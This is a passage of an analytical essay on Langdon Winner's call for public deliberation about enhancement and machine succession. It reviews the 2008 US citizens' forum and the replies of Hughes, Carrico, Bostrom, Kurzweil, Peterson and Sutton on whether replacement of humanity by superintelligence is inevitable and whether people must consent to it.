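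Participants in the forum were wary of enhancement but also had a great deal of hope for it, a much milder reaction than the profound distress Winner had predicted. Other answers were closer to his views. The share who wanted to avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development rose from 39% to 53%. Average support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale, the sharpest drop among the five kinds of spending in the survey. By the end, participants also opposed most of the specific enhancements described to them. The exception was implants that catch diseases early, though before the forum they had supported bionic eyes as well.

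The panels don't show how their members would have reacted to succession, because the organisers asked about enhancement. The briefing's imagined futures included lab-grown organs, a brain chip that loads information during sleep, and a system that identifies people from DNA in sewage. Some of these are unpleasant, but people still exist in all of them. The organisers in effect asked the public about Kurzweil's future rather than the one Winner objected to, even though the Act had named superhuman artificial intelligence as a separate concern.

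Many people who dislike brain implants would probably dislike being replaced even more, but not all of their reasons for disliking implants apply to replacement. Much of the panelists' worry was about money. After the forum, 76% were at least somewhat worried that the average family could not afford enhancements, and 63% thought the government should guarantee access. These concerns are about who gets a benefit, and they have no obvious counterpart if something else takes humanity's place. To test Winner's prediction fairly, researchers would have to describe that prospect to people and ask what they thought of it.

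The participants also differed from the general public. Forty-one per cent called themselves liberal, compared with 25% of Americans, and only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27%. The organisers meant to exclude anyone with a business or campaigning interest, but Powell and colleagues found that 14 of those chosen said they worked for a business involved with the technologies. One participant considered herself a transhumanist. Another, Stuart Scott, was a senior associate of Peterson's Foresight Institute, according to *National Citizen's Technology Forum held on nanotechnology*, a post by Christine on the institute's website. Powell and colleagues suspected that educated people with an interest in science would be less likely to question new technology. If so, a panel closer to Winner's jury might have been more worried.

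### An audience for the recommendations

In Denmark, the Board of Technology organises the consensus conferences and passes the citizens' recommendations to parliament. Recruiters for the American forum told participants that they would be producing advice for policy makers, but *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter on the event, notes that there was no formal link between the results and any official decision. The nearest equivalent to the Danish practice came a year later, on 9 March 2009, when researchers briefed the nanotechnology caucus in Congress and handed out summaries of the recommendations.

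One participant from Wisconsin told interviewers that "we were more of an experiment than anything else", and another said of the report's effect on nanotechnology, "I don't think it will really matter to anyone." Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, found that most people in the Wisconsin group regarded the forum as a research project and expected little political result. Most had enjoyed it, although they found the online sessions chaotic.

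At all six sites, the questionnaires showed that people finished with more confidence in their own ability to discuss such questions and less belief that their opinions could affect political outcomes. This supports Winner's view that ordinary citizens can handle a complicated technology, but he had wanted panels to give people a voice in decisions, and these participants doubted that they had one. Well after the forum had ended, the Colorado participants wrote an open letter asking their representatives in Congress to listen to the recommendations.

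## Transhumanist replies, from 2002 to the present

Transhumanists do not seem to have published a reply to Winner's chapter. Kurzweil answered Winner in person at the 2003 hearing, but the main written defences of transhumanism addressed other critics. In *Citizen Cyborg*, James Hughes (2004) challenged the "technophobia" of the bioethicist Leon Kass and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, according to the book's abstract. Metanexus' *H+: Trite Truths About Technology* replies to the theologian Ted Peters. It grants that Peters and others have reminded readers of some truths about technology, but calls it "foolishly condescending" to assume that most transhumanists do not know them.

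The choice of opponents matters because Kass and Fukuyama object mainly to what enhancement would do to human nature. Winner shared some of their distaste, but he also complained that a small elite was deciding for everyone else. Proving that posthuman lives would be excellent would not answer that complaint. The replies most relevant to Winner are therefore those about power and consent, even if they were aimed at other critics.

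### Hughes's democratic transhumanism

Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, came closest to sharing Winner's concerns. He wrote *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) for a meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science, which later gave Winner its Bernal Prize. Much of the paper criticises the extropians, a mostly American group of libertarian transhumanists, as elitist. In a poll of their email list in early 2002, more than 80% of respondents were male and 56% identified as libertarians or anarchists. Moravec, who sat on the board of their institute, gave a clear example of the attitude Winner objected to. When a critic asked about the social and economic effects of the robots' rise, he replied that "it doesn't matter what people do", because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

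Hughes preferred the World Transhumanist Association, a broader group that he later ran. In its founding declaration, first published in draft in 1999, the group asks for "forums where people can rationally debate what needs to be done". Winner asked Congress for something similar in 2003. But the group also argues in the declaration that people have a better chance of turning technology to their advantage by welcoming it than by trying to ban it.

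Hughes (2002) turned this into a political programme in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*. (The essay is dated December 2002 but also describes a 2003 conference.) Democratic transhumanism is the position that society should welcome enhancement, regulate it and make it available to all. Hughes had to persuade libertarian transhumanists to accept the state and left-wing sceptics to accept the technology.

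He told the libertarians that only governments could guard against disasters such as engineered organisms or machines that reproduce in the wild, because no insurance policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. He also warned that a frightened public would demand bans unless it saw credible regulation. He therefore wanted the state to ensure that enhancements are safe before people use them, and to pay for them through national health insurance. Because he expected automation to destroy jobs, he also wanted a shorter working week and a guaranteed income.

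He told the left that "Luddism is a political dead-end". In his view, left-wing critics confuse technologies with the power relations around them. Technologies "merely create new terrains for organizing and struggle", and can serve liberation or oppression depending on who wins. He argued that rejecting biotechnology because capitalism produced it would mean rejecting every other modern technology too.

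The last point does not apply to Winner, who judged technologies by their particular designs and effects, not by their origin in capitalism. The claim about power relations does conflict with his work, because he argued in 1980 that some technologies seem to require a certain kind of political order. Hughes is right about many cases. A drug that improves memory would have very different political effects if only the rich could buy it than if public insurance paid for it. But his argument does not fit succession well, because succession by definition involves a shift in power. People could still organise afterwards, but their opponents would be more capable than they are.

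### Whether the public may say no

Hughes and Winner are both wary of leaving technology to the market and want the public to share in controlling it. Hughes describes the left's mission as asserting "democratic control and priorities" over how people develop and use technology.

Hughes and Winner disagree about whether the public may refuse an enhancement. Hughes wanted strong regulators, but ones that do not "block transhuman technologies for Luddite reasons". On his account, voters may insist that an enhancement be safe and available to everybody, and they may presumably delay it until it is both, but he does not allow that they might reasonably reject it altogether. Winner's panels would have been free to reject it, although he did not say that Congress should be bound by their conclusion.

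One of Hughes's reasons is a mild form of the inevitability claim. He thought the technologies "will most likely not be stopped", so democrats should work on them. Another is his prediction that people who try to suppress technology will lose public support. Europe's long resistance to growing genetically modified crops is evidence against this, at least where consumers benefit little. He has better evidence on enhancement, since the 2008 citizens' forum made recommendations close to his own programme.

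Hughes's most interesting reason is that minorities need protection. He expected posthumans to threaten ordinary people much as women's liberation threatened patriarchs, and he wanted a strong democratic state to protect people who experiment on their own bodies and minds. In his view, a disapproving majority would have no more right to stop them than to stop a gay couple from living together. This is a serious answer to Winner, who asked what the overwhelming majority of humanity might want but did not say which matters a majority should leave alone.

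However, Hughes's civil-rights argument applies only to what people do to themselves, so it covers most enhancement but very little of Moravec's programme. A company that builds machines able to displace everyone else is not exercising a right over its own body, and other people have an obvious interest in the result. Cases in between are harder, such as a minority enhancing itself so far that it could dominate the rest. Hughes hoped that a common citizenship for humans, posthumans and other intelligent beings would prevent this, and it might, provided that the most powerful citizens continued to accept the law.

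The economist Frank Forman made a related criticism in *Transhumanism's Vital Center* (2005), a friendly review of *Citizen Cyborg*. He summarised Hughes's position as "regulation between resignation and relinquishment", a middle way between accepting whatever the market does and prohibiting technology. But he thought Hughes had neglected democracy as a process. Forman wrote that when Hughes complains that no society is close to an ideal democracy, he mostly means that incomes are too unequal. Hughes says which laws he favours, but not how a divided public should reach its decisions.

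Forman suggested two remedies. One was to let American states adopt different policies, so that people could move to the state they preferred. This would work for many enhancements but not for succession, since nobody can move away from a change that affects the whole world. The other was the Pareto criterion, a rule from economics under which a major change should leave nobody worse off and at least some people better off. This is much more demanding than a majority vote. A future in which robots price humans out of existence would plainly fail it. One in which robots pay for a comfortable human retirement might pass if nobody counted the loss of control as a harm, but many people would.

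### The label "Luddite"

The original Luddites were textile workers in early nineteenth-century England who smashed the machines that were destroying their trade. Hughes uses "bio-Luddite" for an alliance ranging from religious conservatives to environmentalists. In a review for The New Atlantis, Rubin complained that Hughes's *Citizen Cyborg* is full of polemics against bio-Luddites but does not usually take their arguments very seriously.

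The word "Luddite" had worried critics of technology for some time. MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) argued that calling sceptics Luddites "effectively excludes them from policy debates". Its example was a panel that advised the Clinton administration on computers in schools. The panel reported broad agreement, but nearly all its members were known enthusiasts, and it left out prominent doubters such as Neil Postman and Larry Cuban.

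One objection came from Hughes's own side, from Dale Carrico, a graduate student in rhetoric at Berkeley and a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Hughes had helped to found. In *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, Carrico (2004) thought the insult unfair to the historical Luddites, who had good reason to fear for their livelihoods. He also thought it misleading, because people do not oppose or support technology as a whole. For example, you can infer little about someone's opinion of space elevators from their opinion of reproductive cloning.

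Carrico proposed distinguishing "bioconservative" from "tech-progressive" sensibilities. Bioconservatives are hesitant about technology in general and strongly oppose modifying human beings. Tech-progressives support both, provided that legitimate democratic authorities ensure that the people affected share the costs, risks and benefits fairly. He stressed that the reasonable members of both camps oppose reckless and undemocratic development, and that many people lean one way on one issue and the other way on the next. Winner fits this description, since his remarks about posthumans sound bioconservative while much of what he asked of Congress could have come from a tech-progressive.

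Carrico also saw humanity differently from Kurzweil. If humanity has an essence, he wrote, it is "our capacity to explore together what it means to be human". This requires other people, whereas a lone inventor can satisfy the urge to go beyond limits that Kurzweil had picked out. A few enthusiasts who settled the matter by themselves would therefore go against Carrico's version, and he held that people who want to freeze the conversation go against it too. By 2009 he had lost patience with organised transhumanism, and in *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009) he mocked Hughes's movement as a "presumably more progressive Robot Cult".

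Winner complicated the matter by calling himself a Luddite. Nordmann (2021), in *Epistemological Luddism*, describes an exercise that Winner recommended for decades, in which people disconnect from an important technology for a short time to learn about their dependence on it. Winner had his students give one up for a week and write down what happened. Nordmann adds that Winner never wanted to go back to nature or dismantle the technological world, and that his way forward would probably involve "more and better technologies rather than fewer". This is a very mild Luddism, but the exercise depends on being able to disconnect the technology, and nobody could count on being able to do that with a successor.

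### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, answered the bioconservatives in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He answered their fear that becoming posthuman would be degrading in itself by arguing that dignity does not belong to humans alone, and that a posthuman could have both full moral status and admirable qualities. He treated their fear that posthumans would endanger ordinary humans as a separate matter, and pointed out that people of very different abilities already live under the same laws. He expected a continuous range of modified people rather than two hostile species, and thought institutions could cope with it.

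Bostrom's argument hardly addresses the democratic complaint. He thought that individuals should have wide discretion over enhancing themselves, and that parents should normally be able to choose enhancements for their children. That is a view about who should decide, but he defended it against people who think enhancement undignified, not against people who want a vote on whether humanity should have successors. If he is right, Winner should not have called the research "ghoulish" merely because its products would not be human. His argument may even give Winner another reason for early debate. Once posthumans exist and have full moral status, it would be wrong to get rid of them, so the public needs to decide before anyone makes them.

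### Arguments against relinquishment

None of this would matter much if nobody could prevent succession. Kurzweil (2003) gave the fullest argument at the time that nobody could, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, though he applied it mostly to nanotechnology. He argued that technology advances by hundreds of small steps, "each benign in itself", that each step is profitable, and that to stop the process "we would have to repeal capitalism". When he sold speech recognition software, every slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last, and he could not give away a version two generations old. His three main surviving competitors stayed close to one another in quality, and some companies that fell behind went out of business.

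He also thought it would be dangerous for governments to try to ban a broad field such as nanotechnology. The work would go underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it, and terrorists and other irresponsible people would then have all the expertise. A ban that worked would need a totalitarian state.

Yet Kurzweil accepted a limited form of relinquishment, which he called "fine-grained". He endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical things that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also supported a ban on self-replicating machines that carry their own replication instructions, which they would instead have to fetch from a secure central server. He said he and Joy differed mainly over how broad the forbidden areas should be.

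This is a large concession, because someone could build a forbidden replicator underground too. Kurzweil dealt with that risk by calling for regulators, police surveillance and defensive technology. If those measures are good enough for replicators, it is not obvious why similar ones could never work for machines that might replace humanity. His best answer would be that intelligence is useful nearly everywhere, so the ban would have to be very broad. That depends on whether anyone can define a narrower ban. Moravec's suggestion that the law should deny robots the vote is one attempt, although it limits what the machines may do rather than how capable they become.

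Peterson's argument concerned rival countries more than outlaws. In her statement in the House Committee on Science record, she warned that cautious nations would lose the lead and listed advantages that America's competitors had. Their scientists cost less, some competitors ignored patents, and talented people had become less likely to emigrate to the United States. She acknowledged that some people with legitimate concerns wanted delays or bans, but said that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had already examined that approach in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and rejected it as infeasible.

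She also argued that refusing the technology has consequences, which might fall hardest on poor countries because they could lose its environmental benefits. People in those countries would not have consented to the refusal either. This is compatible with Winner's demand for a wider debate, since it is a reason to include them. But it means that stopping is not a neutral default, because people could object to that too.

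### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (a method by which machines learn from rewards) and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, revived the inevitability claim in September 2025. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will go beyond the human level to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

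Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, which was perhaps too generous. The second and third steps are forecasts about research, and Sutton does not tie them to any one kind of system. He expects machines that learn from their own experience to replace large language models, but his argument does not depend on that. The fourth step is plausible if the gap in intelligence is large, but less so if it is small, since the most intelligent people do not generally run governments.

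The argument depends mostly on its first step, that humanity has no common plan. That is true today, but the conclusion requires that humanity will never agree on even one prohibition. Countries can agree on a narrow rule without sharing a view of how to run the world. The test ban treaty that Representative Wu mentioned at the hearing came about during the Cold War, between governments that agreed on very little else. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to verify and would have to last much longer, so it might well fail. But showing that a ban would probably fail does not show that superintelligence is inevitable.

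Kurzweil, Peterson and Sutton all speak as though nobody can stop the technology. Their arguments mostly support the weaker claim that nobody has yet coordinated to stop it, and that anyone who stopped alone would be at a disadvantage. Winner's critique works well when people use the stronger claim to end a discussion. It is much less effective against the weaker claim, because public debate in one country doesn't remove the incentives to continue in another. His call for trans-national institutions was at least aimed at the right problem.

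Winner's attack on inevitability does not address whether succession would be good. Sutton thinks it could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to feel positive about it. Taking "the point of view of the universe", he described a history in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now produces designed beings. In his account, humans and other animals can replicate themselves without understanding how their minds work, whereas designers will understand the intelligence they build and can therefore improve it. He said people may choose to regard these designed beings as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

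Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter, because the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a coming generation of Nazis. Sutton said that he was open to change because humanity's record was "far from perfect". Patel answered that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer. Both objections seem right. Someone dissatisfied with the present has a reason to want some change, but not to accept any change that comes.

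### The consent objection

Several of Sutton's remarks bear on whether humanity had agreed to be succeeded, though Patel did not ask him this directly. Sutton observed that most people have little influence on what happens anyway. They do not decide who controls atomic bombs, and they often have little control even over their own states. This is accurate enough, but Winner had made the same observation as a complaint. That people had no say in earlier decisions does not show that they should have none in this one, particularly if it may be the last large decision humans make.

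Sutton also warned against feeling entitled, as though humans should always have things their way because they were here first. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as one wants, because others will want something else and conflict will follow. He advised people to concentrate on their own goals and families, which they can control. This is sensible advice for individuals. But a laboratory that builds a successor is also insisting on a particular future, and with far more effect than someone who merely objects, so by Sutton's standard it is at least as open to the charge of aggression as its critics are.

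When Patel suggested giving AI systems good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called "a very important point". This is much more considerate than Moravec's remark that people would get used to the robots, but it is hard to reconcile with Sutton's four steps, in which succession happens because nobody can prevent it. A person can refuse a brain implant, and perhaps live among people who have accepted one, but cannot individually refuse to live in a world where machines hold most of the power. For succession to be voluntary, people would have to decide on it together, and Sutton did not suggest how they might do so.
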